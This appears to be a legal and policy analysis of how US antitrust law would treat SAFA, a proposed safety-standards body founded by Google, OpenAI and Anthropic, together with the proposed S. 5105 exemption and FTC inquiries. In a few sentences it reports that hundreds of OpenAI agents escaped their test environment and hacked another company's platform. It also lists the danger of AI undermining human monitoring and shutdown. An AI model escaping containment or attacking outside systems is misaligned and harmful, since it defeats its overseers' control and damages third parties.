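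For AI, the answer may depend on the customer. A company that uses a model to summarise emails can easily switch to a cheaper one, but a company that relies on a model to write complicated software may have only a few alternatives. Judges also look at practical signs of a separate market, such as distinct prices and whether the industry regards the products as a separate group. If SAFA's founders officially define a class of frontier models, a plaintiff will cite the definition as proof that the industry sees a separate market. The founders could reply that they defined the class by how dangerous the models are, which isn't how buyers choose between them.

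Elon Musk's companies X and xAI alleged in an August 2025 lawsuit that OpenAI had 80 per cent of the market for generative AI chatbots, according to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*. This is the best-known figure, but the companies have an interest in it. The web analytics firm Similarweb, which does not sell chatbots, estimated in January 2026 that ChatGPT had a little under 65 per cent of visits to generative AI websites, down from about 87 per cent a year earlier. Gemini had a little over 20 per cent and Claude about 2 per cent.

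Website visits are a poor measure of Anthropic's business because many of its customers are companies that connect their own software to Claude. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic received 40 per cent of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Anthropic's share is therefore 2 or 40 per cent, depending on the market, but the three companies' combined share is close to 90 per cent by both measures. These figures are about a year old, and Similarweb's omit models that people download and run themselves, so they probably somewhat overstate the founders' current position.

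There is good evidence that the companies compete. Google cut the monthly price of its cheapest AI plan from $7.99 to $4.99 in June 2026 and its most expensive from $250 to $200, according to PYMNTS's *Claude Max Customer Sues Anthropic Over Usage Limits*. OpenAI was reportedly considering cuts too, and Meta had begun testing paid subscriptions. Anthropic's heaviest users could get between $600 and $1,500 worth of computing for a flat $200 a month. Companies would have little reason to charge so little if they could comfortably raise prices.

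Meta and xAI have the money to train rival models, and Microsoft both sells OpenAI's models and develops competing ones. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish capable models that anyone can run on rented computers, which limits what the American companies can charge for routine work. A court would ask how many American customers would switch to Chinese models. Cheap Chinese models do little to protect a hospital or defence contractor from higher American prices if it refuses to use them, even on American machines.

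Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, made the academic case against finding dominance. He argued that AI developers usually work with several large technology companies without exclusive contracts, and that leaders in digital markets often fall quickly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after seeming unbeatable in mobile phones. His article is about partnerships between developers and large technology companies, not standards. The Nokia example also suggests that SAFA could harm competition if new developers needed its approval, since Nokia fell because Apple could enter the market without Nokia's approval.

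Subscribers suing Microsoft alleged in *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation* (2025) that ChatGPT's prices had reached 100 to 200 times those of competitors for the same amount of text, during a price war. If that is true and customers stayed, OpenAI had considerable freedom over its prices at the time. But customers may have stayed because ChatGPT was better, and the price war the subscribers described means that rivals were cutting prices.

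On this evidence, OpenAI might have monopoly power over consumer chatbots, though its falling share of visits makes that harder to prove. Google and Anthropic probably have no monopoly in AI models. The lack of a monopoly would defeat most Section 2 monopolisation claims, but not a Section 1 claim.

Suppose each of the three bakers sells 30 per cent of the town's bread. No single baker could keep out a fourth, because a flour mill that lost one baker's business could still sell to the others. If all three threaten to stop buying from the mill, it will probably refuse to supply the newcomer. Under Section 1, a court looks at the combined power of the companies that made the agreement.

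In *United States v. Visa* (2003), a federal appeals court found that Visa and MasterCard had market power jointly as well as separately. Visa had about 47 per cent of card spending and MasterCard about 26 per cent. Thousands of banks then owned the two networks, and the court ruled that the networks had illegally barred these banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards. SAFA's founders seem to have a larger combined share than Visa and MasterCard did, at least in the narrower markets. Their market power would be harmless if SAFA only published test results, since the court objected to rules that stopped banks from dealing with a rival.

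### A hypothetical refusal

The following example is invented. Larch, a developer with 60 employees, publishes the weights of its models and makes money by running them for 15 hospital groups. Each group pays it $2 million a year, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic charge $2.5 million for a similar service. Larch's newest model scores above SAFA's threshold. SAFA refuses to certify it because Larch cannot cut off a dangerous user who has downloaded the weights. Large hospital groups and their insurers then begin to require a certificate.

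Insurers might well do this. Anthropic told investors in November that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). An insurer that cannot judge the danger itself would want someone else to have examined the model.

Suppose first that SAFA never published its rule about downloaded weights and offers no appeal. The hospital groups and insurers have also signed contracts with SAFA, promising to use or insure only certified models. Larch loses 12 of its 15 customers, and the founders raise their price for hospitals to $2.75 million. Larch would ask the judge to treat the contracts as a boycott that is illegal per se, as in *Radiant Burners*. If the judge decided that SAFA's safety argument was plausible enough to deserve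 a hearing, the case would go through the three steps of the rule of reason:

1. Larch must prove harm to competition, and its own lost sales are not enough. The 12 hospital groups now pay $2.75 million for a service that used to cost them $2 million. The founders would say that their models improved. Larch could answer that they still charge law firms, which signed no such contracts, $2.5 million for the same models.
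2. SAFA must give a reason that concerns competition. It could say that hospitals cannot test models themselves, and that one trusted certificate saves them from paying for many separate audits. PYMNTS's *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (2026) listed less duplication and better security among the benefits of cooperation between AI companies. SAFA could also show that users of published weights can remove a model's safeguards.
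3. Larch must show that SAFA could have informed hospitals in a less harmful way. SAFA could have tested the service that Larch runs, from which Larch can cut off a dangerous user. It could also have issued a certificate stating that the weights are public. The contracts add nothing to what hospitals know.

Larch would have a good chance of winning. If serving each of the 12 lost customers would have cost $1 million, Larch lost $12 million of profit in a year, which a court would triple to $36 million.

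Suppose SAFA published its rule a year earlier and an independent panel heard Larch's appeal within a month. The panel upheld the refusal and explained why testing the hosted service would not remove the danger. No hospital or insurer has promised anything. Five hospital groups read the panel's report and leave Larch. The other ten stay, though some pay more for insurance. The founders keep their price at $2.5 million because Larch is still bidding against them.

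| Step | Hidden rule, no appeal, customers bound | Published rule, appeal, no customer bound |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to competition | Hospitals pay more and have lost most of their access to Larch | Prices have not risen, and five hospital groups made their own choice |
| Benefit to competition | Plausible, but SAFA has no record to support it | The panel's reasons support it |
| Less harmful alternative | Test the hosted service and drop the contracts | The panel considered the main alternative |
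| Probable result | Larch wins | SAFA wins, perhaps without a trial |

Releasing the customers from their contracts would help SAFA most. If SAFA published its rule and allowed an appeal but kept the contracts, hospitals still could not choose Larch, and Larch could argue that the contracts amount to a boycott. If SAFA dropped the contracts but kept the rule secret, it could rely on *Consolidated Metal*, in which oil producers remained free to buy rods that the trade association had not approved. The secrecy would then matter mainly if Larch had evidence that the founders had manipulated the decision, as McDonnell & Miller's executives did with the boiler code.

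The case is harder if every large insurer independently decides to demand the certificate. Larch would be almost as badly off as if the insurers had signed contracts, but their separate decisions are not an agreement. Larch could still challenge SAFA's rule, because the founders did agree on that, and could use the insurers' demands as evidence of SAFA's power. If the insurers made the demand together, the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 might not protect them, because it exempts much of the insurance business from federal antitrust law but does not exempt boycotts.

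### Who could sue over SAFA?

The Justice Department and the FTC must prove that SAFA's conduct was illegal, but they do not have to show that it harmed them. If an unlawful agreement raised the price the federal government paid for AI services, the Justice Department could also claim treble damages on the government's behalf. State attorneys general can claim treble damages for people living in their states, but must show that those people lost money. To get a court order against SAFA, a state must show a threatened loss of the kind that antitrust law covers.

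Private plaintiffs face the same requirement, known as antitrust injury. Their losses must come from what makes the conduct unlawful. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). Brunswick, which made bowling equipment, took over failing bowling alleys that owed it money. Competing alleys sued because they would have earned more if Brunswick had let the failing ones close. The Court ruled against them, even assuming that the takeovers were illegal, because their losses came from having more competition.

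Under this rule, some of SAFA's opponents could sue and others could not. If the founders agreed to slow down, Cohere or Meta might gain customers, so neither could normally recover damages for the slowdown, but a subscriber who paid more or got a worse product could. If SAFA shut Larch out of the market, Larch could sue, and so could hospitals that then paid higher prices. A rejected auditor would also have a claim, because it sells the service that SAFA's members agreed not to buy. A person who merely fears a dangerous model has no antitrust injury, and neither does a developer whose customers leave only because SAFA's tests made the founders' models safer.

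Private plaintiffs must also have lost "business or property". A developer that gives its models away and earns nothing from them could have trouble showing such a loss. Under federal law, customers can generally recover damages only if they bought directly from one of the companies in the agreement. A business that pays Anthropic for Claude could therefore sue for damages, but one that pays a software company for a program that uses Claude normally could not. Many states allow indirect buyers to recover damages under their own laws.

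The subscribers who sued over the alleged slowdown in September pay for their plans directly, so they avoid this last problem. They say that slower progress makes a subscription worth less, according to an Associated Press report by Kaitlyn Huamani (2026). They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Five days after they sued, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, as Stan reported. The plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI was carrying out its part of the deal, and OpenAI can respond that it made the decision on its own.

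If a slowdown made a $20 monthly plan worth 10 per cent less for six months, each subscriber would lose $12, or $36 once damages were tripled. That is too little to justify hiring a lawyer individually, but a class action for ten million subscribers would be worth $360 million. The subscribers would still have to prove which better models the companies would otherwise have released, and when. A subscriber suing over SAFA would have the same difficulty, and would also have to show that SAFA's rule caused the delay rather than the developer's own caution.

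Two older cases show that customers and rivals are both willing to sue AI companies. ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft, claiming that a secret agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI had raised the price they paid. A federal judge in California has since dismissed their antitrust claim, though Microsoft failed to force other claims into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. *xAI dismisses its Apple claims* (Constantin, 2026) reported that X and xAI had asked to drop their claims against Apple over the use of ChatGPT in the iPhone, while keeping their monopolisation claims against OpenAI, which OpenAI denies. If that case reaches a decision on the chatbot market, both sides in any suit over SAFA will study it.

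### The November suit over unsafe AI

On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund and two other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Despite the law's name, the suit is not an antitrust case, and the plaintiffs can use the law without proving an agreement, a market or market power. The plaintiffs argue that the companies are building systems they cannot control. They begin with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked another company's platform.

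The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models. They accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). These claims are closer to nuisance law than to antitrust. To sue under the California law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the danger. In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in a case brought by a doctors' association. Private plaintiffs can obtain court orders and the return of money under the law, but not damages.

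The November plaintiffs object that the companies are moving too fast, while the September subscribers object that the companies agreed to move more slowly. The companies could lose both cases without facing contradictory orders, because the subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own, and a company that stopped on a judge's orders would not be making an agreement with its rivals. SAFA might help the defence in the November case, as evidence that the companies are trying to control the danger. But its founders would have to describe it carefully, because the subscribers could quote any claim that SAFA had made all the companies slow down.

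## Should AI companies get an antitrust exemption, and will they?

AI companies have a reasonable case for a narrow exemption that would let them warn one another about dangerous flaws. The case for letting them slow down together is weaker, because customers would bear much of the harm and the companies could profit. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would allow both. It seems unlikely to become law soon, since the FTC's chair and two influential Republican senators have spoken against exemptions for AI companies. SAFA could probably write voluntary standards without an exemption, so having one would matter most when its members exchange information or promise to delay a model.

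### The Banks and Schiff bill

On 23 July Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced S. 5105, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would exempt two kinds of cooperation from federal and state antitrust law. Companies could exchange information and assistance about certain dangers from AI, and they could agree to delay or limit the release, development, training or testing of AI to reduce those dangers.

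The exemption would cover six dangers:

- A hostile country (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) steals, copies, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a likely significant effect on security or public health.
- AI substantially weakens people's ability to monitor it, control it or shut it down.
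- AI improves itself, or substantially helps other AI to improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the dangers above.
- Outsiders could gain unauthorised access to AI, either on behalf of a hostile country or with a substantial risk of one of the other dangers.

A safety standard might also cover fraud, unreliable medical advice or harm to suicidal users, and the bill would not protect cooperation on those. But its item on self-improvement could apply broadly. Developers could argue that any model able to do AI research brings an uncontrollable system closer. If a court agreed, the exemption might protect a pause in most frontier development.

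Companies would have to act for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered danger, and no more than an insubstantial part of the action could serve any other aim. If sued, they would have to prove that they more likely than not met this test and acted in good faith. That would be difficult for companies that also stand to gain from slower competition. Because the defence depends on their motives, a judge might not be able to dismiss a suit before the companies handed over internal emails.

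Suppose tests in February show that new models from three companies could help someone attack a power grid. The companies notify the Justice Department and hold the models back from 1 March. They fix the problem by 1 May but don't release the models until 1 July, because their older models are still selling well. A business customer would have saved $20,000 a month with one of the new models. If a court found the whole agreement illegal under present law, the customer could claim four months of losses, or $80,000, which the court would triple to $240,000. Under the bill, the companies could probably defend the delay in March and April. The customer would then recover $40,000 for May and June, or $120,000 after tripling.

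### What the safeguards leave open

Before delaying anything, the companies would have to describe the danger and the planned restriction in writing to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. They would not need approval or even a reply, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay could last. The notice would stay secret, so subscribers and rivals might never learn that the companies had agreed to delay a model. By contrast, the government announces research ventures that register under the 1993 Act.

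The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a delay if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the delay would probably increase the covered dangers overall, for example by helping Chinese developers catch up. If the companies proved that they were acting in good faith for the permitted purpose, higher prices alone would not be grounds for stopping them.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argued that the bill's safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. Its authors helped to develop the bill through the Law Reform Institute. The safeguards are fairly strong for exchanges of information. A company that received information would need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes, and the exemption would not permit price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts, or exchanges of prices and costs.

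But that list of forbidden conduct does not apply to agreed delays, and the bill does not restrict the delays to the companies' own models. Google and other cloud providers could agree to stop renting computing power to a developer whose model had failed a SAFA test, then argue that they were limiting the training of dangerous AI. They would still have to prove their motives, and the sponsors may not have intended this result, but a rival such as Cohere would have good reason to ask for clearer wording. Congress could solve most of the problem by applying the list to both kinds of cooperation and letting companies delay only their own models.

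The 2015 cybersecurity Act excludes exchanges of customer lists and of plans for future competition from its antitrust exemption. S. 5105 leaves out both exclusions, probably for practical reasons. Companies trying to stop others from copying their models need to compare suspicious accounts, and they would struggle to agree to delay a release without revealing when their models are due. But customer lists and release plans are among the information that most helps competitors coordinate.

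The bill also has no expiry date. Congress can be slow to withdraw an antitrust exemption. It gave insurers one in 1945 and did not remove most of it for health insurance until 2021.

An earlier version gave enforcers more power. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered it in June as the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Companies would have had to notify both the FTC and the Justice Department, and either agency could have ended the protection by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. The July bill dropped the FTC's role and requires the Attorney General to prove the case in court. That change would make the exemption easier for companies to rely on, but would leave the public with less protection if companies misused it.

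### Would the bill cover SAFA?

SAFA's members could probably use the bill for joint tests and incident reports about the six dangers. The bill would protect cooperation through the Frontier Model Forum and "other industrial consortia", according to a press release from Senator Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). It fits SAFA's other functions less well, because setting auditors' qualifications or deciding which developers a standard covers involves neither exchanging information nor delaying a model.

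The bill would protect SAFA's founders, and one of them, Google, endorsed it less than two months before Lehane said he did not expect to need a waiver. John Connell, a Google vice president, said in the press release that the bill would help companies collaborate on "much-needed standards and benchmarks", but he did not mention delays. The exemption does not mention standards, so Google would have to argue that drafting a standard counts as exchanging information or "assistance", which includes data, software and staff.

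Schiff's office did not list OpenAI or Anthropic among the bill's endorsers. This is weak evidence that they opposed it, because most of the listed endorsers were advocacy groups and trade associations.

### Other ways to change the law

Congress could take a narrower step and add AI to the 2015 cybersecurity Act. The Act would then protect Anthropic if it warned OpenAI that a model had given useful help with a pathogen, a danger the Act probably does not cover now. It would not protect the companies if they promised to hold the model back. They would also be relying on an Act that has lapsed twice since September 2025.

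Felstead's proposal to amend the 1993 Act would cover some safety pauses. If Congress left the rest of that Act alone, companies that notified the government would be judged under the rule of reason and would pay only actual losses. The customer in the example above would recover $80,000 instead of $240,000 for four months of unlawful delay, plus interest and legal fees. Congress would probably also have to tell courts to count safety as a benefit. The notification procedure suits planned projects better than emergencies, since researchers who discover a dangerous flaw may need to call a rival the same day, before any lawyer has drafted a contract.

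An exemption for delays could involve much closer supervision than S. 5105 requires. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, companies can cooperate through government-sponsored voluntary agreements. The Attorney General must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the purpose, and each agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of protective equipment during the pandemic. A similar rule for AI could require approval within a few days and end each delay after perhaps 60 days unless officials extended it. This closer supervision would take more of the government's time, and officials would need enough technical knowledge to judge the danger.

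A binding law, such as one requiring every frontier developer to give the government 90 days to test a model, could make an exemption for delays unnecessary. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill, would require audits and impose a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice objected that the audits could expose trade secrets. The penalty may also be too small. One violation would cost 0.0025 per cent of yearly revenue for a developer that takes in $40 billion, so the law would need to count violations separately or impose other sanctions to have much effect.

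| Option | Shared tests and warnings | Agreed delays | Lawsuits by customers and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agency guidance | More certainty about federal enforcement | No protection from existing law | Still possible |
| Adding AI to the 2015 Act | Exempt if they concern listed dangers | Not covered | Possible over conduct outside the exemption |
| Amending the 1993 Act | Rule of reason, already available for joint research | Rule of reason | Possible, but only for actual losses after notice |
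| S. 5105 | Exempt for six dangers | Exempt after notice | Succeed only if the companies cannot prove their defence |
| Binding law | The law can require them | Each company delays because the law says so | Antitrust suits fail if companies only obey the law |

### The missing guidelines

Agency guidance is the easiest option because it does not need Congress. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, calling them outdated. The FTC's vote was three to two, with Ferguson dissenting. In February 2026, with Ferguson now chair, the two agencies opened an inquiry into a possible replacement. They asked which topics, new technologies and business models the guidance should cover, and how law and economics had changed since 2000. Comments were due by 24 April.

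Many of the replies raised AI, with free-market groups and security researchers asking for much the same guidance. Just Security reported that the research organisation RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the Law Reform Institute and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute had requested guidance on AI security. It also cited Abbott's letter for the Mercatus Center. The technology policy group ITIF had complained separately about the missing guidance on standard-setting.

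The agencies had not issued any guidance on AI security when the Just Security article appeared, after the bill was introduced in July. Antitrust experts were still calling for guidance in November, which suggests that the agencies had not issued any by then.

Restoring the old guidelines would not help SAFA's founders much. Under those guidelines, the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of each affected market. By the available estimates, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together have close to 90 per cent. A separate safe harbour covered joint research if at least three independent rivals could do comparable work. The founders might have qualified, since Meta, xAI and Microsoft also develop advanced models, but it would not have covered rules about who may sell a model. Neither safe harbour applied to agreements that are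 illegal per se.

New guidance would be more useful if it were based on companies' conduct instead of their market shares, as the agencies' 2014 statement on cyber threats was. The agencies could say, for example, that they will not challenge companies for exchanging purely technical descriptions of dangerous flaws. A company's lawyer could then approve an exchange in an afternoon. But private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue, which is the main reason Just Security also called for legislation.

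### Does fear of antitrust law deter cooperation?

The most direct evidence comes from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. In testimony quoted by Just Security, he said that antitrust law had made members take "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to recognise distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. They had not discussed how to counter it. This fits the April report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect copying. The three companies seem willing to compare what they have seen but nervous about agreeing on a response.

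Meserole knows what the Forum's members discuss, although those members would also benefit from an exemption. The rest of the evidence is less direct. Just Security reported that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers for limiting cooperation, but they do so in private conversations, which are hard to check. It also quoted a 2024 Institute for Law & AI analysis that predicted cautious lawyers would not allow much contact between ordinary employees of rival labs. Just Security acknowledged that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

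Nobody appears to have measured how much more the companies would share if they had an exemption. The nearest comparison is the recent lapses of the 2015 Act. Michael Daniel saw little change in sharing during them, but he was describing companies that already shared information about cyber threats.

If AI companies don't share information about misuse, the harm could be considerable. Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to a one-page summary from Senator Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so each account could look like an ordinary heavy user's. Companies may notice such campaigns sooner if they can compare accounts and network addresses with each other.

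Meserole said that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped to narrow the lead to 4 to 6 months. The UK's AI Security Institute instead compared closed and open-weight models, and estimated the gap in their cyber abilities at 6 to 10 months in 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. Neither estimate shows how much antitrust law contributed to the narrowing, because Chinese labs also do their own research and some copying would continue however well the American companies cooperated.

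Just Security's case for agreed delays relies on examples. One company might release a powerful model only to trusted partners at first, so that hospitals and power companies can fix their systems before hackers get similar tools. If a rival released a comparable model to everyone, Chinese labs could copy that one, and the first company would have lost sales for little benefit. Similarly, a company that gave the government 90 days to test a model would launch 60 days after a rival that gave only the 30 days requested in a recent executive order.

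These examples show why a company might not take precautions alone, and current law gives it little room to agree on them with its rivals. But the government could require the same precautions from everyone, so the examples do not show that the companies need an exemption. An exemption would be more useful in an emergency, because Congress could not act within days.

### The case against an exemption

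Hanley and Rao called the companies' request a ruse, but their October article proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Their position is therefore compatible with much of what SAFA plans to do, as long as its founders remain subject to antitrust law.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce found a similar preference among its antitrust experts on 17 November. It had asked them whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI abilities should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. Some thought a business review letter would suit the problem well. One wanted regulation before models reach the market, arguing that the leading developers had shown they would not put safety first. Another was open to either an exemption or guidance for explicit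 coordination, fearing a "slippery slope" otherwise.

The experts' names and number are not public, so the result is more useful for its arguments than as a measure of professional opinion. Several experts distrusted Congress. One thought a single statutory exemption was unlikely to be coherent or good for competition. Another said new technology could make a statute obsolete, while agencies can amend guidance more easily. But this also makes guidance less reliable, as the IEEE found with its patent policy.

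The same expert objected to letting agencies trade competition for safety. *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it, and officials who accepted safety as an excuse might later have to accept other social goals. But if the ruling prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety against competition, only Congress, not agency guidance, can make an otherwise illegal pause lawful. Guidance, the experts' preferred solution, therefore works well for joint tests and warnings about flaws, where existing law is already fairly tolerant, but it would give companies little assurance about an agreed slowdown.

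The broader exemption would also be hard to police, because the companies would know far more than the Justice Department about how dangerous a model was and how long repairs should take. A delay that began for good reasons could last longer than necessary, as in the power grid example, and officials would have trouble proving it. Sharing a technical warning is less risky, because a rival can use it to fix a model without anyone withholding a product from customers.

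An exemption could help or hurt small developers. S. 5105 would protect them as well as the largest labs, which would help because they cannot easily pay lawyers to review every conversation with another company. They might also gain customers while the leaders paused. But they would lose an important remedy if the exemption let larger companies jointly deny them computing power.

On this evidence, Congress would do better to treat technical warnings and delays separately. An exemption for technical warnings would probably do some good and little harm. An exemption for delays should at least require an outside body to confirm the danger, set an end date, and tell the public afterwards.

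### What officials have said

Ferguson has been the most prominent critic in the administration. He said at Georgetown University on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that request both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was worried about barriers to entry. He presented this as his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and said that President Trump would set the government's AI policy, so his remarks do not commit the FTC to challenging SAFA.

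Two Republican senators went further at a Judiciary Committee hearing the same day, according to a Politico item that Mark (2026) reposted in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, accused AI executives of using warnings of disaster to secure a monopoly. Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let three or four of the most powerful companies collude. They were objecting to exemptions for talks about making AI safer, so they may oppose more than a coordinated slowdown. Both sit on the Judiciary Committee, which normally handles antitrust bills.

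The Trump administration called AI companies' requests for a broad exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors away, Law360 reported in October. Law360 did not name the companies. In April, however, the administration had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, according to Just Security. Officials seem more willing to help American companies protect their models from China than to let them compete less with one another.

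### What is the FTC investigating?

The FTC is also investigating AI companies, but over possible harm to consumers, not SAFA. In Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (30 September 2026), a senior official described an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The announcement came a day after technology leaders signed the White House accord (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). The official said that Ferguson was concerned about the companies even before OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but that the hack made the matter more urgent.

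An FTC spokesperson later confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for information about potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The inquiry began in the summer, before the public dispute over antitrust waivers.

The FTC sent the demands on 14 October. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to a person familiar with the inquiry cited in *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). The agency also plans to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations. The official who spoke to Reuters had named METR as one target. METR's founder was on SAFA's list of possible scientific advisers.

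This inquiry could affect SAFA even though it does not concern competition. If the FTC found that a company had misled customers about its safeguards, SAFA's founders would have a stronger argument for independent tests. But a company that overstated in its advertising what a SAFA certificate proved could also face a consumer protection case. The White House accord leaves enforcement to the companies, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) pointed out, so the FTC's existing power to punish deception may matter more than the accord.

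The government has also begun to demand some of what SAFA was planning to standardise. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a federal group that Ferguson co-chairs, announced that AI companies must immediately report and fix safety incidents. If that demand becomes enforceable, SAFA's members will have less need to agree among themselves on when to report, though they may still want a common reporting format.

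### Can an exemption pass?

S. 5105 has support in both parties. Its U.S. House companion, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), has six Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to the House Judiciary Committee. But both bills will lapse if they have not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. With little time left, the sponsors' best chance is to attach the exemption to legislation that Congress must pass.

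*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 17 September 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The exemption gained more attention once Amodei and his critics began arguing about a slowdown. That may have hurt its chances, because its sponsors had presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese copying, and some senators now see it as permission to form a cartel.

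An exemption limited to sharing information has a better chance. It would fit the administration's promise to help companies resist distillation, and Congress could add it when it next renews the 2015 Act. Cybersecurity Dive reported that business groups and security experts have cited advances in AI as a reason to renew that Act. But Congress might pass another short extension that doesn't mention AI.

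Congress probably won't pass an exemption for delays unless the administration changes its mind or there is a serious accident. SAFA's founders hope to launch it by about early 2027, so they will have to write its first rules on the assumption that ordinary antitrust law applies, even if Congress passes an exemption around then.
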